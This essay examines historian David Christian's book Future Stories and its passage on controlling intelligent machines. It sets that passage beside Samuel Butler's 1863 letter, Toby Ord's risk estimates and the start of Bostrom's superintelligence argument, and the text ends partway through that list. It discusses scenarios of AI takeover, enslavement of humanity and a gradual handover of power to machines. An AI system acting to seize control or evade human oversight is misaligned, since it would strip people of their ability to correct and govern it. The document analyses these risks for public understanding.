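# David Christian on artificial intelligence and technological risk in Future Stories

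## David Christian, Future Stories and its way of thinking about the future

*Future Stories: What's Next?* is a book by the historian David Christian about how living things, especially people, prepare for the future. Little, Brown Spark published it on 7 June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the book concerns the nature of time, the biology of anticipation and the history of forecasting. The last part covers the human future and includes several sections on the technologies of the next thousand years, one of them about artificial intelligence. Christian's views on these technologies depend a good deal on the method he develops earlier in the book and on his view of what makes humans unusual.

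### From Big History to the future

Christian, born in 1946, began as a historian of Russia. He took his doctorate at Oxford in 1974, taught at Macquarie University in Sydney from 1975, and wrote about Russian peasants, including their diet and their use of vodka. In the 1980s he started reading far outside his field, and in 1989 he began teaching a course that ran from the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, to the present. Human beings hardly came up in the first half of the semester. He calls this kind of study Big History, and it draws on cosmology, geology, biology and the human sciences to cover the whole past. He later founded the Big History Project with Bill Gates to bring the subject to secondary schools.

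In the introduction to *Future Stories*, which ranges across many fields, Christian admits that he is "not a specialist in future thinking". He takes as his model the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who wrote a book about biology while conceding that some of his knowledge was second-hand. In a Times Higher Education profile, *David Christian* (2018), he said more bluntly that historians who get facts wrong deserve what they get, but "the risk of occasionally getting nuances wrong is a risk worth taking." Readers can therefore expect the book to synthesize other people's expertise on both bacteria and machines.

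At first the course stopped at the present. In *Zukunft denken*, the German edition of the book, Christian recalls that after a lecture in the early 1990s, one of his best students told him that he had covered fourteen billion years and could not now ignore the next hundred or so and leave the class on a cliffhanger. He thought she was obviously right. The following year he and David Briscoe, a biologist who lectured on the course, added a session on the future, unsure whether that meant the next ten years or the next million. Briscoe suggested that they prepare very little. They tossed a coin in front of the students to decide who would be the optimist and who the pessimist, then took turns describing good and bad futures. They shared one microphone and had to fight for it when one thought the other was talking nonsense. They did this for several years.

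The guide to his recorded lectures, *Big History*, has a slightly different version. In it, Christian credits more than one student and admits that he had shared "the historian's taboo on considering the future". He also gives three rules that he still holds to in the later book: the future really is unpredictable, people who think carefully about it still do better than people who don't, and the thinking has to start from existing trends. Christian explains in *Historie przyszłości* (2025), the Polish edition, that he took the student's advice when he wrote his history of the whole past and gave its last chapter to the future. He later expanded that chapter into *Future Stories*.

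### Four parts and ten chapters

Christian organises *Future Stories* around four questions, which Freedenberg (2022) outlines in a review for Shelf Awareness. In Part I Christian asks what the future is. He contrasts the everyday picture of time as a river, carrying everyone toward something unknown, with one common among philosophers, in which time is more like a map and the future is already somewhere on it. In Part II he asks how living organisms cope with the future, moving from single cells to plants to animals with brains. Part III is about human beings: how foragers may have thought about time, how Mesopotamian, Chinese, Greek and Roman elites practised divination, and how probability, statistics and computing changed the way people predict the future.

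Christian doesn't turn to what might actually happen until Part IV. Chapter 8 covers the near future, roughly the next hundred years. Chapter 9 covers the middle future, from about a thousand to millions of years ahead, and includes a passage on whether people could control intelligent machines. Chapter 10 covers the fate of the Sun, the galaxy and the universe. The book therefore discusses the human future mainly in two of its ten chapters.

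### Three steps, from a bacterium to humanity

Christian uses *future thinking* to mean all the ways, conscious or not, in which living things anticipate what may happen. It covers both a person judging whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives and a bacterium swimming toward food. Christian defines the term this broadly because he believes that all organisms do the same three things: they prefer some futures to others, they detect trends in their surroundings that hint at which futures are likely, and they act.

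Christian's main example is *E. coli*, a single-celled bacterium, which gets most of a chapter. He explained the steps in a radio interview, RNZ's *David Christian* (2022). The first is to have a preferred future, which for the cell is to survive and reproduce. This preference is not conscious but lies in the DNA, which codes for just those proteins that give the cell a good chance of doing so in its usual environment. The second step is to read trends. The cell detects outside conditions, such as temperature, and proteins carry the signals through its interior by changing shape. If there is food ahead, moving forward will probably help. The last step is to act, which here means swimming. Publishers Weekly's review of *Future Stories* mentions the whiplike tails, called flagella, that drive the cell in the appropriate direction.

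Christian freely uses words like "bet" and "prefer" to describe chemistry, where they apply only loosely, but his argument works without them. He points out that an organism that moved at random would not survive, so any lineage still alive today must have some mechanism that adjusts its behaviour to what will probably happen.

In chapter 8 he puts humanity through the same procedure, with the three steps as headings.

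1. **Which futures do we want?** Christian looks for overlap between different ideas of a good future. He goes back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French thinker who wrote about human progress, and then to modern global visions that try to balance growth against limits. In the RNZ interview he pointed to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which he believes every member state has signed, as a detailed programme of this sort.
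2. **Which futures look most likely?** Here he sets the long growth trends against planetary limits and against trends that are already levelling off. He lists the politics of the future separately, as an unknown. Out of this he draws four general scenarios for the century.
3. **What should we do?** For Christian the answer has to involve cooperation on a global scale, and he thinks too much pessimism is itself a hazard, because people who expect the worst stop working to prevent it.

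The analogy is weak at its first and third steps. A bacterium inherits its preferences, but eight billion people have to negotiate theirs. Christian recognizes this and turns to another biological example. A large organism is trillions of cells acting together, and he asks whether humans could learn to collaborate as well as those cells do. It's a good question, but the comparison overstates how closely human interests align. The cells of one body carry nearly identical DNA and mostly live or die together, whereas a state can gain from a move that leaves everyone else worse off.

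### Why the past, and Collingwood's objection

Christian relies mostly on the second step, reading trends, because nobody has been to the future and we can't ask anyone what it is like. "Our only clues about the future lie in the past," he writes, and he compares living to driving a race car while staring into the rearview mirror.

People can use regularities in the past to predict the future, though some are stronger than others. In Christian's summary of *Future Stories* for the Next Big Idea Club, a sensible person would sooner bet on a horse that has won eight of its last ten races than on one that has come last in eight. A thirsty impala can likewise judge the risk of going to the nearest waterhole by how often lions have turned up there. Some trends are steady enough for confident prediction, but those that depend on individual human decisions are much less so, which is why Christian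 thinks political and economic forecasting is so hard.

In his first chapter, Christian illustrates the uncertainty of the future with a Bank of England inflation forecast from May 2013. The chart is a single line up to that date, because the figures are known, and then opens into a fan. Three years out, the Bank could say only that 90 percent of the likely outcomes lay between a 0.5 percent fall in prices and a rise of almost 4.5 percent. Christian turns the fan on its end and uses it throughout the rest of the book as a general picture of the future, a cone of possibilities that widens with distance.

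Christian thinks better data would narrow the cone of possible futures, but never to a single future. He sides with twentieth-century physics, above all quantum mechanics, in which some events are unpredictable in principle. This physics ended the hope, available to physicists after Newton, that complete knowledge of the present would yield complete knowledge of the future. He also considers this good news, because a partly open future leaves room for choice and therefore moral responsibility.

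Many historians would still say that thinking about the future is not their job. The philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood insisted that the historian's business is the past, and that a historian who claims to determine future events in advance has misunderstood what history is. Christian replies that studying the past is the key to most kinds of future thinking, so it makes little sense for historians to keep out of it. He cites the historian E. H. Carr, who agreed that historians cannot foretell particular events but thought they could find broad patterns that usefully guide action. He also cites Confucius's advice that whoever wants to know the future should look to the past.

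The two sides disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. Collingwood was attacking the claim to determine what will happen, which Christian doesn't make. "What I cannot do is predict the future in detail," Christian writes, though he excepts rare cases such as eclipses. They still disagree about whether the large trends of history are regular enough to be worth a historian's time as guides to what comes next, and the answer surely depends on the trend.

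### Collective learning and the next fifty years

Christian trusts the growth of knowledge more than any other human trend. He explains it by *collective learning*, the human ability to share information and build it up over generations. Other animals learn from each other too, and groups of chimpanzees have their own ways of cracking nuts, but their stock of knowledge does not keep growing. Human language conveys enough information, precisely enough, that communities generally gain knowledge faster than they lose it. Some of that knowledge also speeds up further learning, since better ships, the telegraph and the internet all let more people exchange ideas.

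Christian sees this as the source of human power. The human population grew from perhaps six or seven million at the end of the last ice age to about 900 million by 1800 and nearly eight billion by 2020. Total energy use has risen about twenty-five times since 1800.

Christian finds grounds for both hope and alarm in this trend. A species that has always been inventive will presumably keep inventing, including in response to climate change. But the same inventiveness, he told RNZ, produces both "staggeringly powerful weapons" and sustainable sources of energy. Which use prevails depends on cooperation, and his optimism about that has less of a track record to support it. His evidence is the United Nations, specifically its development goals and the team it managed to send into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear site in Ukraine during the war. He calls such an organisation new in human history. By his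 own racecourse rule, that should count a little against his optimism, because global cooperation of this kind is less than a century old, while collective learning is as old as humanity.

In the boldest sentence of his introduction, Christian argues that humans have become so powerful in the past century that what they do in the next fifty years will shape the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth and the places it inhabits, for thousands and perhaps millions of years. He offers no calculation for this, but the claim is easier to accept once one sees that it is about how long the effects will last, not what they will be. For example, we can be sure that a species that dies out in this century will still be missing in a million years without knowing what the world will look like by then.

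### Global and existential catastrophe

Some lasting effects could fall on humanity itself, and people who study such dangers sort them by whether humanity could recover. A *global catastrophe* does great harm worldwide, but humanity could recover from it. Cook (2016), in *What is the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years?*, describes it as the death of a tenth of the population, or about 800 million people today. A plague as bad as the Black Death on every continent would be a global catastrophe. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and, according to *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), spread across the continent within six years, leaving tens of millions gravely ill. Europe eventually recovered.

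An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, and an *existential risk* is a risk of this. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life as well as those that would destroy it. People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe. One possibility in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* (2024) is a permanent new dark age, in which survivors have descendants but civilisation never comes back.

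Christian's own range of futures includes outcomes this bad. *Possible Futures Over One Hundred Years* (Diana, 2022) reproduces a chart from the book, and a commenter there quotes the wording at the bottom as "Collapse to extinction". This label combines outcomes that the definitions separate, since a collapse that lasts two centuries is a global catastrophe and one that never ends is existential. The second step is also harder to apply to the worst of these outcomes. We can learn from past plagues and fallen empires, but humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so estimating its likelihood requires something other than counting past cases.

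## What the book says about artificial intelligence

In *Future Stories*, Christian treats losing control of machines more intelligent than people as one possible cause of existential catastrophe, and he cites the philosopher Toby Ord in support. He discusses the danger briefly, late in the book, in the chapter on the middle future, alongside several other developments that could change what human beings are.

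Christian turns to artificial intelligence on page 345 of *Big Future*, the 2025 Korean edition of *Future Stories*. The details below come from a short extract from that page, translated back into English, and from the edition's chapter headings and publisher's summary, so they give his meaning but not his exact words.

### The passage on controlling intelligent machines

Christian starts with the *control problem*, which he considers crucial for AI research. The problem is whether people will be able to control machines more intelligent than themselves, and how they could keep such machines acting as intended. People control a horse or a power station by understanding it well enough to foresee what it will do. They would lose that advantage with a machine that could plan better than its operators.

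He then describes the frightening version, in which intelligent robots rise up and enslave or exterminate our descendants. Extermination would be an existential catastrophe, and so would permanent enslavement.

A robot uprising is also the version familiar from films, and it leaves the machines' motive unexplained, though it suggests that they resent their masters or at least want to be free of them. Nick Bostrom's better-known argument does not depend on either motive, since a machine could push people aside merely because they stood in the way of a goal they had given it.

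Christian relies on Ord for the claim that this could lead to existential catastrophe. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys the dangers to humanity's long-term survival. In the retranslated extract, Ord seems to have predicted the disaster. That overstates his view, since he deals in probabilities, and the error may come from translating the text from English into Korean and back. Christian borrows specialists' judgements through much of the book, and a reader who wants the reasons behind this one has to read Ord.

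The worry about AI is part of a broader one that Christian raises in chapter 7. He argues that the scale of modern innovation has made people collectively arrogant. The idea of progress encouraged them to think they could remake the Earth for their own purposes, and the wealth that followed seemed to prove them right. But their new powers have side effects that nobody can fully predict, and Christian thinks some of these could destroy humanity.

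### Butler's letter of 1863

Christian also quotes a much older source, the English novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were making their own successors and that machines would one day regard humans as humans regard horses and dogs. Butler was then farming sheep in New Zealand and hadn't yet written a novel. He gave the warning in a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, which he signed "Cellarius" and sent less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

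Project Gutenberg's *Canterbury Pieces* includes the full text of the letter, "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler opens by describing his generation's pride in its mechanical inventions and says he means to "humble our pride". He traces machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and finds that they have developed far faster than any animal or plant. He therefore proposes to treat them as a new kingdom of life.

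Butler thinks usefulness to people determines which machines survive, much as natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them. The bulky clocks of the thirteenth century gave rise to the small watch, and he suggests that if everyone came to use watches, clocks could die out like the great prehistoric reptiles.

Butler then asks what sort of creature will succeed humanity as the ruler of the Earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, which he says will do for machines what intellect has done for people. Over the ages, he expects humans to become the inferior race and to be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

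By themselves these lines sound like a threat. In the letter, though, a long and admiring portrait of the machines comes between them. Butler's machines feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, and they never have a guilty conscience. They also treat their animals well. He expects people to be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are in their present "wild state", since the machines will depend on them for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines. (When *The Press* reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, the newspaper left out both the line about successors and the portrait, but kept the horse and the dog.)

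This kindness depends on the machines' need for people, and Butler doubts that the need will last. Machines already help to make other machines, he writes, and people have every reason to take this further. Meanwhile people need the machines more each day, and more people spend their lives tending them. He concludes that humanity should declare war to the death on machines and destroy every one. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible only proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

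Butler is partly joking, as when he says that nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines. He later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed most of its machines. Some reviewers thought those chapters mocked Darwin, which Butler denied. But his last step is a serious argument that a society can lose the ability to give up a technology long before the technology is intelligent, and without anyone being conquered.

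In Christian's robot scenario the machines turn on people, whereas Butler describes people handing over control a little at a time because each step is convenient. This gradual handover could still end in an existential catastrophe. If humanity lived like well-fed dogs and could never go back, it would have lost most of its future even if everyone was content.

### Possible, likely or near

Christian writes that machines could rise up and destroy or permanently subdue humanity, but he does not estimate how likely this is or when it might happen.

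Butler and Ord, the two writers Christian cites, don't settle how likely the danger is or when it might come, because they disagree. Butler thought the supremacy of machines was certain and called it "simply a question of time", but he gave no date and expected it to take ages. Ord thinks a catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years is unlikely, with about a one in ten chance. Both think it could happen, and Christian cites them only for that.

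Elsewhere Christian is careful about degrees of confidence. In the introduction, reproduced at length in *Истории будущего*, the Russian edition (Christian, 2023), he borrows from Leibniz the idea of "moral" certainty, which is good enough to act on but not infallible. His examples are that the sun will rise tomorrow, that he will die one day and that the government will go on demanding taxes. A rebellion of intelligent robots is obviously far less certain. Freedenberg also credits him with making clear when he has solid evidence and when he is speculating, and by that standard the robot scenario is speculation.

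The passage's position in the book is weaker evidence than it seems that Christian thinks the danger is remote. He put it in the chapter on the middle future, which begins about a thousand years from now, and he has the robots turn on our descendants, but the chapter also covers the important technologies of the next thousand years, including the next ten. He may have put AI there because its effects could last so long, or because it belongs with other technologies that might alter the species, and neither reason implies that he expects it to arrive late.

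Butler's 1863 letter is also a good test of Christian's method, because Butler found a strong trend in the past and extended it, as Christian recommends. He was right about the direction, since machines are now far more capable and need much less supervision than they did in his day. But he couldn't tell from the trend how long the process would take or whether people would keep control at the end of it. That depends on what people decide, and Christian thinks trends that depend on human decisions are the hardest to predict.

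### Among new technologies and new kinds of human

Christian begins chapter 9 by defining a middle future. He then sets out four scenarios and discusses humanity and the Earth a thousand years from now and the emergence of new kinds of human being. According to the Korean publisher's summary, he asks which technologies will matter most, whether people could migrate to other stars and how the species will evolve.

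*Transhumanism* is the idea of using technology to change human bodies and minds beyond their present limits. People who disagreed about how far to go might end up very different from one another. Migration to other stars could have the same effect more slowly, because it would isolate populations almost completely, and populations that live in different conditions and stop interbreeding evolve in different directions. Publishers Weekly quotes Christian's question whether the two processes together will "split humanity into many subspecies".

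Distance would also interfere with collective learning, the source of human power in Christian's account. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for the answer to a question. Each settlement would have to build much of its knowledge alone.

AI's most obvious role in this future is as a tool. A ship or colony that can't wait eight years for instructions would need machines able to run things and solve problems without help from Earth. This usefulness would also make AI dangerous, because the more a crew left to its machines, the less it could do if they went wrong, and nobody at home could step in. Automation and ordinary work don't appear in the chapter headings or the publisher's summary.

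AI could also become an extension of the people who use it. Butler himself later took a similar view of machines. In "Lucubratio Ebria", published in *The Press* in July 1865, he describes them as extra limbs instead of a rival race. In his account, an early ape picked up a stick to help it walk, later found that the stick also worked as a lever, and so learned that it could control more limbs than it was born with. Butler thinks the mind grew along with this extended body, while the bee, which has no hands and never learned to extend itself with tools, has stayed much the same for centuries. He calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal whose machines are part of it.

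On this view, a person whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a computer would be doing what humans have always done. The control problem would remain, but it would become a question of how much of their thinking people could hand over before the decisions stopped being theirs.

The remaining possibility is that machines replace humanity, and here the question about new human species complicates the question about control. According to the Korean publisher's summary, Christian asks whether beings remade by technology and adapted to other worlds could still be called human. If they could, even when they look and think quite unlike us, it is less obvious why an intelligent machine that had inherited human knowledge should count as the end of humanity rather than another branch of it. Butler goes further in his first letter, where he describes the successors as morally better than the people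 who built them.

One reply is that how the change comes about matters. People who alter themselves or their children over many generations have at least some say in the result, whereas the people in the robot scenario are enslaved or killed. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the case of a gradual handover that everyone accepts at each stage. To judge that case, people would need to know which futures they want. This is the first of Christian's three steps, and humanity has never agreed on it.

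### What Christian has said about AI elsewhere

Christian had written about intelligent machines before *Future Stories*. In 2015, Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and other thinkers, asked what they thought about machines that think. Christian (2015), in *Is Anyone In Charge Of This Thing?*, answered as a Big Historian. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, one 69,000th of the age of the universe, and they built machines that could do complicated calculations on their own less than a century ago. He argued that we need a history of thinking to understand such machines. He placed that history within a longer one, in which the universe produces increasingly complex networks, held together by energy, each with properties its parts lacked.

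This account presents thinking machines as the latest stage in a process that began long before there were people, which makes them easier to see as a continuation than the passage about robots does. But the title of the answer already raises the question of control, so the concern in the 2022 book wasn't new to Christian.

Some talks about the book cover AI more than others. In Skeptic's interview *Transhumanism, Interstellar Migrations, the Fate of Our Species, the End of Time*, Michael Shermer and Christian discussed the philosophy of time, how organisms manage the future, and the next hundred, thousand and million years. The magazine's list of topics doesn't include AI.

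The Royal Institution in London gave AI more prominence. Christian lectured there on 20 November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the institution titled the lecture *Preparing for the future: Evolution, AI, and interstellar travel*. The recording lasts about 76 minutes. The accompanying description doesn't state Christian's view of AI, and it shares much of its wording with the publisher's description of the book, which also groups AI with human evolution and interstellar travel. The lecture's title and description therefore aren't evidence that he had changed his mind about the danger or come to think it was closer.

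## AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

When Christian writes about dangers in the next hundred years, he usually names nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. He discusses controlling intelligent machines a chapter later, among the technologies of the middle future. He doesn't estimate probabilities for any of these dangers, so the difference is one of emphasis. His view still differs greatly from that of Toby Ord, who ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century.

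### Four scenarios for the century

In chapter 8, Christian sorts possible futures into collapse, reduction, sustainability and growth. These names come from the Korean edition, and his own English word for reduction may be closer to "downsizing". He adapted the idea from futures studies, where Jim Dator had long taught people to plan for several very different futures rather than one.

The collapse scenario could happen if people failed to control something they had made, such as nuclear weapons. In the growth scenario, the upward trends of the past two centuries continue. Reduction, judging by its name, means that the human economy shrinks without collapsing. Sustainability needs the most cooperation, because people everywhere would have to slow the kinds of growth that damage the planet while science and invention continued.

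Christian seems to think a successful century would lead to something like sustainability. He told RNZ that if humanity gets through the next hundred years, a period of stasis will follow, lasting perhaps a few centuries, as people take planetary limits more seriously. People would keep inventing things even while their economies grew slowly, and they would almost certainly begin migrating to other planets.

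AI is hard to place in this scheme. It could speed up growth, help engineers design cleaner power, or cause a collapse. But the scenarios differ mainly in how much people produce and consume and whether the planet can sustain it, and losing control of intelligent machines is a different kind of failure. In Christian's scheme, a rich, peaceful and green world might count as sustainable even if its people, like the contented domestic animals in Butler's letter, no longer decided anything important.

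Christian described something close to this case in 2023, when he wrote that even a stable, sustainable period might end with people engineering their own replacements, possibly very clever machines. He called this a sort of transcendence. In *Future Stories*, the machines that displace people are a path to existential catastrophe. The two views are compatible if people choose their replacements in the first case and have them imposed in the second, but that distinction depends on who is in control, which the four scenarios don't cover.

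### The dangers Christian named in 2022

Christian argues in chapter 8 that the next hundred years are a political issue, because people now face problems that no country can solve alone, such as climate change, the threat of nuclear war and new pandemics. He compares humanity's task to steering a spaceship the size of a planet, with billions of people from over 200 countries and millions of other species on board. He chose the three examples to show why cooperation matters, so the absence of AI from the list doesn't establish that he leaves it out of the chapter.

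AI is also missing from two other pieces from 2022, RNZ's write-up of an interview with Christian and his essay *The Case for Optimism*. In September, during the war in Ukraine, he told RNZ that he was optimistic about cooperation but could never be completely confident, since people have weapons that could destroy much of the biosphere in a few days. The write-up also covers climate change and pandemics. In November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christian (2022) warned in the essay that human creativity can produce nuclear weapons and genetically engineered viruses as well as solutions.

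A short essay and a radio interview are weak evidence of what anyone believes. The essay is stronger evidence than the interview because the relevant passage is about inventions that could turn against their inventors. Christian included engineered viruses, so he wasn't limiting himself to dangers that had already done great harm. The most likely explanation is that AI wasn't among the first examples he thought of, even though he had described the danger in a book published five months earlier.

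Unlike Christian, the historian Michael Bess of Vanderbilt University puts AI on his list. In *Planet in Peril*, also published in 2022, he names AI, fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as four technologies whose dangers require a response from the whole planet. He wants to strengthen the United Nations gradually so that it can provide that response, and Christian agrees about the remedy. But Bess starts from the technologies and asks which human powers have outgrown human institutions, which makes AI an obvious candidate. Christian's examples are problems that governments already recognized in 2022, when few governments treated AI as a danger on that scale.

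### Whether the case for optimism carries over

Christian begins *The Case for Optimism* by reporting that the United Nations' index of human development, which combines life expectancy, education and living standards, had fallen two years in a row, mainly because of the pandemic. He then argues that pessimism, like optimism, can be naive. Natural selection has given people nervous systems that react faster to threats than to opportunities, and the media report bad news with relish. He offers several reasons for hope, mostly about climate change.

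His first reason is collaboration. Networks for exchanging goods and ideas have grown from loose ties between small communities to the Silk Roads and, since the sixteenth century, to the whole world. Besides the Sustainable Development Goals, he cites the Paris climate agreement, which he says every nation had signed. He grants that such agreements deserve scepticism, but says a formal global consensus on what a good future might look like would have been inconceivable a century ago.

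That scepticism looks more justified now that the United States has left the Paris agreement. The pandemic was discouraging too. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk updating his book, Ord recalls that he had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did for a few months, but then people divided along the usual national and political lines.

AI is harder still because a company can train a new model on its own computers with little visible from outside, whereas outsiders can estimate a country's emissions and inspectors can count warheads. The temptation to defect is also strong, because whoever keeps going while others slow down may gain a large lead. Ord describes how, in 2023, a race between a few AI laboratories became one between the largest companies on Earth.

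Some of the people in that race now want to slow it down. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calling for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. Amodei also wants coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Ferguson distrusts the sudden agreement that followed. He thinks the chance of rational decision-making usually falls to zero once everyone is talking about an issue.

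Robert Wright reads history much as Christian does. His book *Nonzero*, as Fortune (2026) describes it, argues that encounters in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss have largely shaped human history. Yet Wright is alarmed about AI. In his new book, *The God Test*, which he discusses in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he argues that AI is a threshold on the scale of the entire history of life and that people will need new forms of international governance to meet it. So one can accept Christian's trend toward cooperation and still doubt that it will move fast enough, since it took thousands of years to produce the United Nations and AI companies release new models every few months.

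Christian's comparison of humanity to a body is less reassuring about AI than about the other risks. He argues that natural selection favoured genes that made cells cooperate and communicate, and that people are starting to form a global super-organism in which each person's survival depends on everyone's. Even if he is right about people, intelligent machines would not be cells of that body. They share none of its ancestry, they might not need it to survive, and any disposition to cooperate with it would have to come from their training.

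Technical inventiveness is a better reason. Christian points to how quickly scientists developed vaccines during the pandemic, and Ord was just as impressed. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and experts expected this one to take at least two, but several were ready within one. However, the vaccines came after the virus had spread, and they could still save millions of people because the disease was never going to kill everyone. If people lost control of a machine, a remedy that arrived a year late might be no use.

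AI also differs in how invention affects the danger. Better solar panels don't make the climate problem worse. Ord finds similar technologies in biology, such as systems that clean indoor air and sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen, which systematically help defence more than attack. Some AI research is like this, including work on detecting when a model deceives its users, but a lot of it isn't. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which gives companies a reason to build and deploy more powerful models.

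Christian's view of capitalism depends even more on the particular problem. He thinks capitalism can adapt to a sustainable world because it has changed so much before. Employers in the nineteenth century profited by holding down wages, but businesses in the twentieth found they could make large profits while workers' living standards rose. He expects firms to find similar opportunities in clean energy, with governments steering them. This is plausible for climate change, where a firm can make money by selling the cleaner product.

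AI companies have some incentive of this kind, since customers don't want software that ignores them, but it is strongest for everyday faults that customers notice. A small chance of a worldwide disaster doesn't affect sales, and the company that caused one would suffer only a fraction of the harm. Ord adds that laboratories that were once fairly academic and cautious came to depend for computing power on corporate partners who want products quickly. Christian's condition that governments steer therefore matters much more for AI than for solar panels.

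His last reason is that attitudes change. Few people took climate change seriously in the mid-twentieth century, but by 2022 he thought governments, businesses and voters were close to a tipping point. This reason applies to AI better than his others do. Ord says public awareness of the danger from AI has increased significantly since he wrote his book. But serious climate policy came decades after the first warnings, and people may not have that long with AI.

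### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The main estimates are below.

| Cause | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals differ from people's | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
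| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 |

The total also includes about 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian governments. Undark (2020) expresses the same total as a five in six chance of making it through the century.

Ord warns that the numbers are neither objective nor precise, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA calls even that margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Even if Ord had overstated the risk from AI threefold and understated the risk from nuclear war threefold, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. But a threefold error in just one figure could erase AI's lead over engineered pandemics.

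MichaelA also found it unclear which AI risks Ord's 1 in 10 figure covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, which is close to Christian's robot uprising, but he also mentions people gradually handing more and more power to machines, and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the figure excludes these last two, his total for AI would be higher.

Ord and Christian differ partly because they are answering different questions. Ord counts only extinction and other permanent losses. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still not qualify, and he says he rated it low partly because scientists know of no way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. Christian asks which problems require countries to work together, and the threat of a global catastrophe is enough for that. A reader could accept every number in the table and still agree with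 Christian that preventing nuclear war is urgent.

Christian's use of Ord's work shows that the rest of the contrast is real. In 2023 he cited Ord's total of 1 in 6 as the likelihood of a profound collapse, adding that nobody should take such estimates too seriously. His examples of possible causes were nuclear weapons, engineered or uncontrollable pandemics, and failure to deal with climate change. In Ord's table those causes add up to less than 4 percent, or about 1 in 28. More than half of the total comes from AI, which Christian didn't mention.

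These figures are from 2020, and Ord has since changed his mind about several of the dangers behind them. In *The Precipice Revisited* he says the existential risk from climate change has fallen. The world is no longer on the worst emissions path scientists had modelled, partly because people acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along.

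Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen, which supports Christian's emphasis on it in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow again after decades of decline. The United States and Russia could not renew New START, their last major arms treaty, beyond February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field.

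The changes in pandemic risk are mixed. Vaccines arrive faster, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak, and AI has become part of the problem. Ord worries that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will help more people learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but the chance that someone will rises with the number who can. This connects engineered viruses and intelligent machines, which Christian treats as separate dangers.

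Ord's view of AI itself changed most. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values and relentlessly pursued victory. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people should treat each other, so he thinks the difficulty is now making them care about ethics, not informing them about it. He also took some comfort in the fact that they weren't inherently agents and might level off near human ability. That comfort has mostly gone, because developers have turned them into agents, as he thought they could, and the best models have passed human experts in some fields.

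## Christian's account and the literature on AI risk

When Christian warns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, the modern writer he names is Ord. Ord had worked on the problem for years alongside Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did more than any other to make it a subject of serious debate. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Ord was one of Bostrom's first choices for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in April 2024. Christian could easily have encountered Bostrom's ideas through Ord, but his warning about robots doesn't show that he did.

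The choice of subjects in chapter 9 doesn't settle the matter either. In the German edition, Christian divides the next thousand years into managing a planet, new energy technologies, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, transhumanism and travel beyond Earth. People at Bostrom's institute worked on three of these. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was an early hire at the institute. But futurists were already discussing these technologies together in the 1990s, and Christian read widely in futures studies.

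The question of control is older still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the subject from Good to Bostrom and counts Butler's letter among its forerunners. Christian could have met the question in any of these works, or in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) or Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), but his warning shows only that he drew on Ord and Butler.

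### Bostrom's argument

Christian asks whether people could control machines cleverer than themselves, then describes what might happen if they couldn't. Bostrom tries to explain why it would happen. His argument has four main premises.

1. Machines may come to surpass people. Bostrom calls such a machine a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. It doesn't matter to the argument how anyone builds it.
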